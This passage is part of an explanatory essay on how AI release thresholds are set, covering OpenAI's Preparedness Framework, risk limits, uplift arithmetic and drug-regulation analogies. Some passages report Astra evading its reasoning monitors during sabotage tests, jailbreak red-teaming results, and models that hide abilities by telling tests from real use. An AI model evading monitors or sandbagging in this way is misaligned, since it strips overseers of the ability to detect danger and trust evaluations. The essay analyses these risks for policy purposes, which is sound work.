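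The framework had called for a halt to development until OpenAI specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical, and in it OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described a revision as future work. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards at length when it released the model, but outsiders had no standard written beforehand to compare them with.

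### When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk

Once OpenAI had found that Astra was Critical, the release depended on whether safeguards met the Preparedness Framework's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. For Astra, the group worked from an internal report, and OpenAI published a summary that left out details useful to attackers.

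The summary reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on a set of difficult jailbreaks for cybersecurity, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That test covered the model alone. OpenAI also uses filters that can block an answer, monitors accounts, and runs a system that watches the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet the agreed criteria. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them.

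Other results were less reassuring. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes did.

The public can't tell how OpenAI weighed these results. No published figure shows whether a refusal rate of 85 per cent would also have been enough, or how many successful evasions would have stopped the release. OpenAI may have such figures internally, since staff choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard under the Preparedness Framework. It has not published a number for how much remaining risk would count as sufficiently small.

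Critics raised this problem well before Astra. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it promised "stronger requirements" for what it means in practice to sufficiently minimize a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that the phrase could fit any level of danger and was therefore almost uninformative. The post called several of the proposed safeguards sensible but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

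Safeguards work in layers, so a weak filter may matter little if account monitoring is strong. Attackers also change their methods, so a refusal rate measured on known jailbreaks can soon be out of date. These are good reasons not to base the decision on one refusal rate or to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but they don't explain why a developer couldn't state how much risk is allowed to remain once all the layers are in place.

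Google DeepMind has the same gap. It allows an external release when safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", but it gives no figure and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Meta has no fixed set of tests for every model. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the risk level before safeguards, and either can approve release after reviewing the risk that remains.

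### Irregular's method for deriving a capability level

In these cases, experts used their judgement to decide what the scores implied about capability and whether the safeguards were sufficient for release. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes a procedure for the first decision.

Testers sort tasks that require the same ability into difficulty levels. They run the model on each task several times and calculate its success rate at each level. The rate usually starts near 100 per cent and falls towards zero as the tasks get harder. Testers also choose a cutoff rate in advance; Irregular gives 10 per cent as an example. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate crosses that cutoff.

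Suppose that Heron, the invented model, has these success rates at exploiting software flaws:

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 85% | 50% | 14% | 2% |

Heron is at level 4 if its capability level is defined as the hardest level at which it succeeds at least 10 per cent of the time. It would be at level 3 with a cutoff of 50 per cent, and at level 1 with a cutoff of 90 per cent.

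The next step compares the levels with a threat model, which here means an account of the abilities that a particular kind of attack requires. There is often more than one way to carry out an attack, and each way has its own minimum requirements. The model poses the threat if it meets all the requirements of at least one of them. In symbols, if *L*(*c*) is the model's level on ability *c* and *r*(*j*, *c*) is the level that route *j* requires, the model poses the threat when there is some route *j* for which

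*L*(*c*) ≥ *r*(*j*, *c*) for every ability *c* that the route needs.

One route to a fully automated attack on a large company's network might require level 4 at exploiting flaws and level 3 at lateral movement (getting from one machine in a network to others). Another might require level 4 at writing deceptive emails and level 4 at lateral movement. If Heron is at level 4 for exploiting flaws, level 5 for emails and level 2 for lateral movement, it can't complete either route. A newer version that reached level 3 for lateral movement would complete the first, even if nothing else had improved. Averaging the three levels would hide how much that one step mattered.

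Irregular's method makes the reasoning behind a finding easier to challenge than it is in the Astra finding, where a critic can only argue about what "many" and "hardened" mean. With Irregular's method, a critic could argue that a particular task belongs at level 3 rather than 4, or that an attack needs less lateral movement than the analysts assumed.

Choosing the cutoff still takes judgement. Even at a success rate of 10 per cent, an attacker who can make 22 independent attempts has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A low cutoff makes sense where failure has no consequences for the attacker. It makes less sense where one failed attempt would alert the victim, or where a rate of 10 per cent means that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, since trying again would not help.

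The hardest levels also tend to have the fewest tasks, so failing them all can be weak evidence that a model has not reached that level. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges. If each challenge counts as one independent attempt, a model with a true success rate of 10 per cent would fail all seven 48 per cent of the time, so a tester using Irregular's example cutoff could not have ruled the level out from that result. Ruling it out with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 failures in a row.

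Irregular's procedure ends with the abilities an attack requires. It doesn't cover how likely someone is to attempt the attack, how much damage would follow, or how much of that damage is tolerable. Irregular left linking capability levels to risk thresholds for later work.

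## Cutoffs derived from a tolerable level of risk

Irregular's method identifies the attacks a model could carry out, but not how much harm is tolerable. A regulator that sets a risk threshold decides that limit first, and analysts then work backwards from it to a capability.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue for this order in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. In their example of a limit, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X or Y.

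### From a limit on harm to a capability

Once the limit is set, analysts build risk models of the main ways an AI model could cause that kind of harm. They then look for the level of ability at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which testers can check for in the usual way.

Besides choosing a number, the regulator has to decide which harms the limit covers, over what period and where. A 12-month period would suit companies' planning, but it would miss a weapon that takes several years to build. A limit that covers fewer hazards should be stricter, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. US space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch. When they replaced those limits with a single one for all three dangers, they set it at 100 in a million,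 about the sum of the old limits.

For an existing danger such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would limit the increase that AI causes. They would state the limit in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Their main argument is that a capability threshold can catch a harmless ability or miss a harmful one, whereas a risk threshold limits the harm itself. Risk thresholds also let developers measure every danger in the same unit. Without a common unit, a developer could set separate capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity and unknowingly accept ten times as many expected deaths from one as from the other. As with capability thresholds, setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a bad result afterwards. Since the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards,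 developers can replace old ones with better ones.

The main objection to deriving cutoffs from a tolerable level of risk is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. Critics also object that a general-purpose technology has too many consequences for its developer to answer for. Koessler and colleagues reply that the regulator can specify which consequences count, as courts do when they decide who is liable for an injury.

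A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easy when the estimates are so uncertain. One remedy is to divide an attack into stages and have different assessors estimate each, so that no assessor estimates the whole risk. Setting a threshold also requires unpleasant judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

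They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them. For now, companies should use them mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then rely on the capability thresholds. A company could also compare its risk estimate directly with the limit. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, without having to cancel the release.

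This is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it weakens the case for risk thresholds, because a company that may set aside estimates it considers unreliable can also do so simply because it dislikes the result.

### Where other industries got their numbers

Under US aviation rules, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them.

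AI has no such accident record, so nobody could start this calculation. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, since an hour spent drafting letters carries much less risk than an hour spent looking for software flaws.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its safety goals on comparisons with other risks. For people living near a plant, the risk of death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer. The commission also compared nuclear power with coal, which it called "the competing form of generating electricity". It uses the goals mainly to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements, which is similar to the indirect role that Koessler and colleagues propose for such goals in AI.

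The commission could identify the people at risk and a competing technology with the same benefit. In its 1983 version of the goals, it considered individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. An AI developer can't define the people at risk by distance, because people use a model all over the world. AI also has no equivalent of coal, an older technology that provides the same benefits as nuclear power and has a known death toll.

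Britain uses two limits for the annual risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. To set limits like these, British regulators looked at risks people already accept, such as driving. Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The duty grew out of the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, and regulators in many other countries and industries have adopted it. Critics call the duty vague and say it encourages too much caution.

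The British duty might suit AI better than a single limit because it pushes a developer to reduce risk even when the estimate is already below the unacceptable level. But to apply it, a regulator has to know roughly how much risk another safeguard would remove. Developers can report how often a filter stops known jailbreaks but can't yet say how many attacks it prevents, so nobody can tell whether a filter that costs $5 million a year is worth the money.

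These histories may make the numbers seem better founded than they are. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits. The limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British limits for transporting dangerous substances set the acceptable annual probability at 1 in a million, while Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels set it at 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

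Some regulators are also averse to large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. By contrast, a regulator that limits only the expected number of deaths would treat one death every year and 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years as equally bad.

### Calculating the permitted uplift

A simple calculation shows how a tolerable level of risk can become a cutoff. Suppose terrorists attempt *N* biological attacks a year. Without AI, each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and a successful attack kills *D* people. Expected deaths are then *N* × *s* × *D* a year.

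Now suppose that a model multiplies the probability of success by *u* and changes nothing else. The extra deaths are

(*u* − 1) × *N* × *s* × *D*.

If the regulator tolerates at most *T* extra deaths a year, the largest permitted uplift is

*u* = 1 + *T* / (*N* × *s* × *D*).

In an illustrative case without AI, attackers make 10 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each success kills 1,000 people. That gives 10 expected deaths a year. If the regulator tolerates 15 extra deaths a year, the permitted uplift is 1 + 15/10, or 2.5. The regulator would then accept one successful attack every 40 years on average instead of one every 100 years.

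The table shows what happens if the analysts are wrong about *s* by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Success probability without AI | Expected deaths a year without AI | Permitted uplift | Success probability at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 16 times | 0.16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2.5 times | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.15 times | 1.15% |

The tolerance is 15 deaths in every row, but the cutoff ranges from 1.15 to 16. Claude Opus 4's multiple in Anthropic's trial was about 2.5. If that multiple carried over to real attacks, which is a separate question, the model would pass easily in the first row, land roughly at the cutoff in the second and fail by a wide margin in the third. Claude Sonnet 4, with a multiple of 1.7, would also fail in the third.

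Waiting for more evidence about *s* wouldn't help much. With 10 attempts a year, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is 90 per cent if *s* is 1 in 1,000 and 37 per cent if *s* is 1 in 100, so such a decade wouldn't let the analysts rule out either value.

A tenfold error is plausible. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman and colleagues) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The top of that range is about 23 times the bottom, and other experts disputed even that range.

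The success probability may rise by *T* / (*N* × *D*), which is 0.15 percentage points in every row, whatever the value of *s*. Testers wouldn't need to know *s* if they could measure that rise directly, but no trial could detect so small a change in the success of real attacks. Instead, they measure performance on substitute tasks, where success is much more common, and analysts need *s* to apply the resulting multiple to real attacks.

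The formula also assumes that the model affects only the chance of success. But a model might also encourage more people to try, or help them kill more people when they succeed. If it multiplies attempts by *a* and deaths per success by *d*, the limit of 2.5 applies to the product *a* × *u* × *d*. A model that doubled the number of attempts could then raise the chance of success by only 25 per cent. If all three factors rose equally, each could rise by about 36 per cent. Testers who looked at one factor at a time might not notice that the combined increase had reached the limit.

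### Asking experts for the missing numbers

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows the nuclear industry in using expert estimates of these quantities, because no formula exists for calculating them directly from test scores. The experts estimate each quantity separately for several levels of AI capability, discuss their answers and then estimate again.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted deceptive emails to employees of a large US company, gets into its systems and installs malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of completing the malware step at 25 per cent without a language model. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts what the chance would be with one.

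The researchers described the hypothetical model's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The experts saw five of the puzzles, from easiest to hardest, and for each one assumed it was the hardest the model could solve. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to write down an estimate, discuss it within their group and give a final answer.

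Eleven of the 20 invited experts agreed to take part. Only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misreading what was asked. The table gives the range of final answers in each group, including partial answers from two experts who left early.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
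| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups agreed about weak models but disagreed sharply about strong ones. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that solved hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware, which involves many connected problems. It also doubted that many criminals would know how to use a model well.

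The discussions moved people towards their own group's view. One member of Group A raised an estimate from 40 to 55 per cent after discussing the fourth puzzle. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion of the fifth puzzle had shifted attention from how hard it was to how closely it resembled a real network. The same expert might have given a very different answer in the other group.

The split among the experts could decide whether a model is released. Suppose a regulator allowed this step's chance of success to rise to 2.5 times its original level, or 62.5 per cent. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzle, the five experts' final estimates were 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75 per cent. Three of these are over the limit, but the average of all five is 58 per cent, so a regulator that used the average would approve the model.

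Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the time short, and that the rising order of difficulty may have biased the answers upwards. They argue that more puzzles wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it's about what solving puzzles implies about real attacks. They recommend tests closer to those attacks, including trials that measure uplift.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

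Many of the same researchers then modelled whole attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's spies stealing secrets. Each model estimates the expected economic damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

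To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities, estimating each one as if the previous step had worked. Small errors compound when multiplied, so an analyst who overestimates each of five probabilities by a fifth will get a final probability about 2.5 times too high.

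The researchers estimated each quantity for a world without AI from crime data and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each risk model. They then asked how each quantity would change if attackers had full access to an AI model at a given level on Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Because this assumes full access, the results describe the danger before any safeguards.

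Nine human experts worked on only one of the nine models, which describes a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. After a discussion, they made the estimates again. Doing this for all nine models would have taken far too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts and supply the remaining estimates. A computer then drew thousands of combinations of values from the ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

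In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage. Expected damage fell in the other two, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers doubt that these decreases are meaningful. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original data. A narrower range that leaves out a small chance of very large losses lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

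The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average didn't reliably report more uncertainty than the others.

For the small-company attack, the researchers could compare the human and simulated experts. Their probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplying estimates magnifies these gaps. If three quantities are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about 37 times lower. In the full model, the two groups' estimates of the increase in damage differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

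That is about as large as the error in *s* that raised the permitted uplift from 2.5 to 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They present the models as a way to find out which assumptions matter and where experts disagree.

### Raman and colleagues' proposed limits

Raman and colleagues didn't wait for better estimates. They argue that thresholds should be "good, not perfect" and should err on the side of safety. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, their recommendations treat a model as an intolerable risk if it does any of the following at a relevant stage of an attack:

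- It raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to an expert's level, provided that the gain is at least 10 points.

In Anthropic's trial, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the average score for attack plans by 17 points and Claude Opus 4 raised it by 38. The second rule would therefore have flagged only Opus 4, the model that Anthropic released with stronger safeguards.

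The first rule is much looser than it looks. With an illustrative 10 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, a real increase of 25 percentage points in the success rate would mean 2,500 extra deaths a year. A tolerance of 15 deaths a year allows an increase of only 0.15 points. A 25-point rise on a written exercise may correspond to a far smaller rise in the success rate of real attacks, but the regulator needs to know how much smaller before it can say what the rule permits.

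Raman and colleagues chose 25 points, a level they call "substantial", to leave some room before the danger becomes severe. They didn't derive it from a tolerable number of deaths. They note that it roughly matches a warning level Anthropic had used. Ideally, they would add an explicit tolerance and estimates of likelihood to their thresholds, but for most dangers they offer descriptions or blanks to fill in.

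Raman and colleagues base their cutoff for deception on a different concern. A model that can tell when it is being tested might hide a dangerous ability, which would undermine every other cutoff. They therefore propose treating a model as intolerable if it can distinguish tests from real use at least 60 per cent of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals are safe. Guessing would give 50 per cent. They have little confidence in the 60 per cent figure, because a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random and score 50 per cent.

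### The charge of false precision

A critic could reasonably question the value of this arithmetic, since writing "2.5" when the cutoff could be 1.15 or 16 suggests knowledge that nobody has. A company could also choose favourable assumptions and present the result as science. Koessler and colleagues warn about this, saying that numbers can give a convenient estimate "an added veneer of plausibility".

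The best reply is that a capability threshold rests on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the purpose of these frameworks as keeping risks "within tolerable levels". A developer can't know that a capability threshold does this without some idea of how much risk is tolerable and how likely the capability is to cause harm. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored OpenAI's framework 0 per cent on whether it stated its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

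The earlier formula can be run backwards to find how many extra deaths a developer accepts by choosing a given cutoff. A developer that sets its cutoff at an uplift of 2.8 accepts 18 extra deaths a year if the expected number without AI is 10, and 180 if the expected number is 100. If the developer publishes only the 2.8, the cutoff still depends on an assumption about the starting risk, but outsiders can't challenge that assumption. If the cutoff is a phrase such as "meaningful help", they can't do the calculation at all because they have no uplift figure to put into the formula.

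Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain estimates. Experts who see the individual numbers can identify the ones they dispute, whereas two people who both call a risk "high" may not notice that they disagree. The malware study, for example, traced a gap of more than 30 percentage points to a disagreement about whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks.

The reply doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and a regulator that published only the 2.5 would deserve the criticism. The regulator could instead publish the whole range and check whether the verdict changes within it. In the illustrative case, a model with an uplift of 1.1 passes in every row of the table, and one with an uplift of 20 fails in every row. For a model with an uplift between 1.15 and 16, the verdict depends on how often attacks would succeed without AI, which can't be determined by testing the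 model further.

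## Cutoffs set by the costs of wrong approvals and wrong refusals

A regulator with a fixed limit on harm refuses every model that exceeds it, however useful the model is. If the limit is 15 extra deaths a year, the regulator would refuse a model that would cause 20 deaths but prevent 500 by speeding up medical research, and approve one that would cause 10 deaths and whose only benefit is slightly better advertisements.

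Some decision analysts hold that no level of risk is acceptable or unacceptable in itself, because refusing a model also has costs. They would set the cutoff where the total expected cost of wrong approvals and wrong refusals is lowest.

### Deriving the cutoff

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong approval, minus any good the dangerous model would also do. Let *B* be the cost of a wrong refusal, which is the benefit people lose when a regulator blocks a safe model.

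A regulator who approves the model expects to lose *p* × *L*. One who refuses it expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *B*. Approval is the better choice when

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *B*,

which rearranges to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If a wrong approval costs 99 times as much as a wrong refusal, the cutoff is 1 per cent. If it costs nine times as much, the cutoff is 10 per cent, and if the two mistakes cost the same, it is 50 per cent.

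This cutoff applies to a probability, so the analyst still has to work out what a test result implies about *p*. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. If 2 per cent of models of this kind are dangerous, then 200 out of 10,000 are dangerous, and 20 of those pass the test. Of the 9,800 safe models, 9,310 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a regulator with a 1 per cent cutoff approves it. If 10 per cent of such models are dangerous, the same calculation gives 1.2 per cent, and the regulator refuses a model with the same test result.

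### The drug-approval precedent

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the costs of wrong approvals and wrong refusals in drug trials. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will look effective, whatever the disease. In an earlier version of the paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) traced such conventions to manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences from denying a dying patient a drug that works.

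To replace the convention, Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harm from each mistake using a study of death and disability in the US in 2010. The harm from rejecting an effective drug depends on the severity of the disease, which they scored from 0 to 1 using the deaths and disability it causes among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They set the harm from approving a useless drug at the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment, which was 0.07 on the same scale. They then multiplied each score by the number of patients.

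They also counted the costs of the trial itself. If the drug is useless, the people who take it in the trial suffer side effects for nothing. If it works, each additional participant delays it for everyone else. They then computed the trial size and significance level that together gave the lowest expected cost. The table shows some of the results from the 2015 version.

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each trial group |
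|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives cutoffs of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By this reckoning, the usual 2.5 per cent cutoff is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous" to criticise regulators as too strict or too lax without specifying what is at stake for patients.

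The figures depend heavily on an assumption that half of all drugs entering these trials work. For pancreatic cancer, a significance level of 27.9 per cent would then mean that about 22 per cent of approved drugs were useless. If only one drug in five worked, the same level would make 53 per cent of approved drugs useless. Rerunning the 2015 model with this lower success rate reduces the best level for pancreatic cancer to about 7 per cent. That is about a quarter of the original level but still well above 2.5 per cent, so there is still a case for setting different levels for different diseases.

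Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from a regulator's existing rule to the costs that would make it the best one. A trial with a 2.5 per cent significance level and a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effective drug would be ideal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02. All 25 deadly diseases they studied are more severe than that.

### Carpenter and Ezell on the fit with AI

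An analyst trying to do the same for AI would have no equivalent of the disease study. If Carpenter and Ezell are right to doubt that anyone can list the harms from AI, there is no reliable *p* or *L* to put into the formula.

They do see an advantage in approval regulation that the formula leaves out, because it takes the evidence about *p* as given. *Certified Safe* quotes them as saying that a regulator is likely to have a higher bar for launching a product than the company does, which gives companies a reason to do more testing than they otherwise would. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar point about compliance, noting that a drug company can't sell a drug until the regulator approves it, whereas rich technology companies can treat fines as a routine expense.

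Carpenter and Ezell also say the number of companies might be "so large as to defy manageability". *Certified Safe* replies that few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But it also estimates that the cost of training a model capable enough to fall under its scheme will drop from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The regulator would then have to supervise many more companies or exempt models it once thought worth checking.

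Review also delays approval, which has some of the same effect as a refusal. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that no AI developer's lead lasted longer than a year, so even an 11-month review could take up most of the time a new model is ahead of its rivals.

### Why only added harm counts

The formula compares approving a model with refusing it, so *L* should include only the harm that approval would add, often called marginal risk. If criminals can already get the same help from another model, refusing this one won't stop them, and the harm they would do anyway doesn't count toward *L*.

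The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It recommends comparing each release with existing tools and with the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers. A release that surpassed the closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

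The same reasoning applies to benefits, although developers have less reason to point this out. Suppose a model would bring a net benefit (*B*) of $10 million if it is safe and cause a net loss (*L*) of $990 million if it is dangerous. The cutoff is a 1 per cent probability that the model is dangerous. If a rival's model already provides 90 per cent of both the benefits and the harms, *B* falls to $1 million and *L* to $99 million, and the cutoff is still 1 per cent. A similar model makes the decision less important, but it justifies a looser cutoff only if it reduces the added harm by a larger proportion than the added benefit.

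### "Similarly safe or safer"

In drug regulation, researchers use non-inferiority trials to test whether a new drug is not much worse than the standard treatment. A slightly less effective drug might still be worth having if it has milder side effects. Before the trial, the researchers set a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept. The new drug passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

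Suppose the standard drug cures 80 per cent of patients, the new one cures 79 per cent, and the margin, meaning how much worse the new drug is allowed to be, is 5 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, the new drug could plausibly be up to 4.5 points worse, so it passes. With 200 in each group, it could be up to 8.9 points worse, so it fails even though it still cures 79 per cent. The company has to show that the new drug is within the margin, so it can't pass by running a trial too small to detect a difference.

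In a comparable rule, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk.

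The Code allows developers to ignore "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk. They must also keep a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference model. The Code gives no number for either phrase, whereas a drug company has to state its margin before the trial.

The Code is stricter about which models can serve as references. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so a rival's closed model would rarely qualify. The reference must also have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code was published. A model whose developer skipped part of the assessment because the model was "similarly safe" doesn't meet that condition, which makes it harder to build a chain of models that each rely on the one before. If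 a reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

### When a rival releases first

Under some developers' policies, the required safeguards also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with a High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, which must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision meant OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the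 Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

The effect of lower safeguards on overall risk depends on which model attackers use. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts with each of two models. One company's safeguards stop 95 per cent and its rival's stop 60 per cent, so 45 attempts succeed. If the stricter company relaxes its safeguards until they stop only 65 per cent, 75 succeed, which breaks OpenAI's condition. But if all the criminals have already moved to the rival's model, 80 of the 200 attempts succeed both before and after the change. To use the clause honestly, OpenAI would have to show that attackers had already switched, but it can't see its rival's users.

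*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects to the clause on principle, because it makes the amount of risk OpenAI will accept depend on other companies. If every developer adopted the clause, all their standards could fall to just above those of the least careful developer. They wouldn't keep falling indefinitely, because no developer could set its standards below those of the rival that triggered the clause, but they could fall again whenever a less careful developer appeared.

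Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to explaining in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep its models' risk acceptable in absolute terms, whatever other companies did. It dropped that promise because, if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace of AI development. When an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small.

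Anthropic's commitments about competitors mostly call for more caution. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards. But if a competitor is equally advanced and careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

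Reasoning about marginal risk is also weakest in that case. Suppose five companies each plan to release a similar model, and any one of the models would give terrorists enough help to cause 15 extra deaths a year. Each company can truthfully say that if the other four go ahead, its model will add no deaths. If all five release their models on that reasoning, 15 more people die each year. A regulator with authority over all five can avoid this by treating the releases as one decision. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would probably be for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers.

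### How small increases add up

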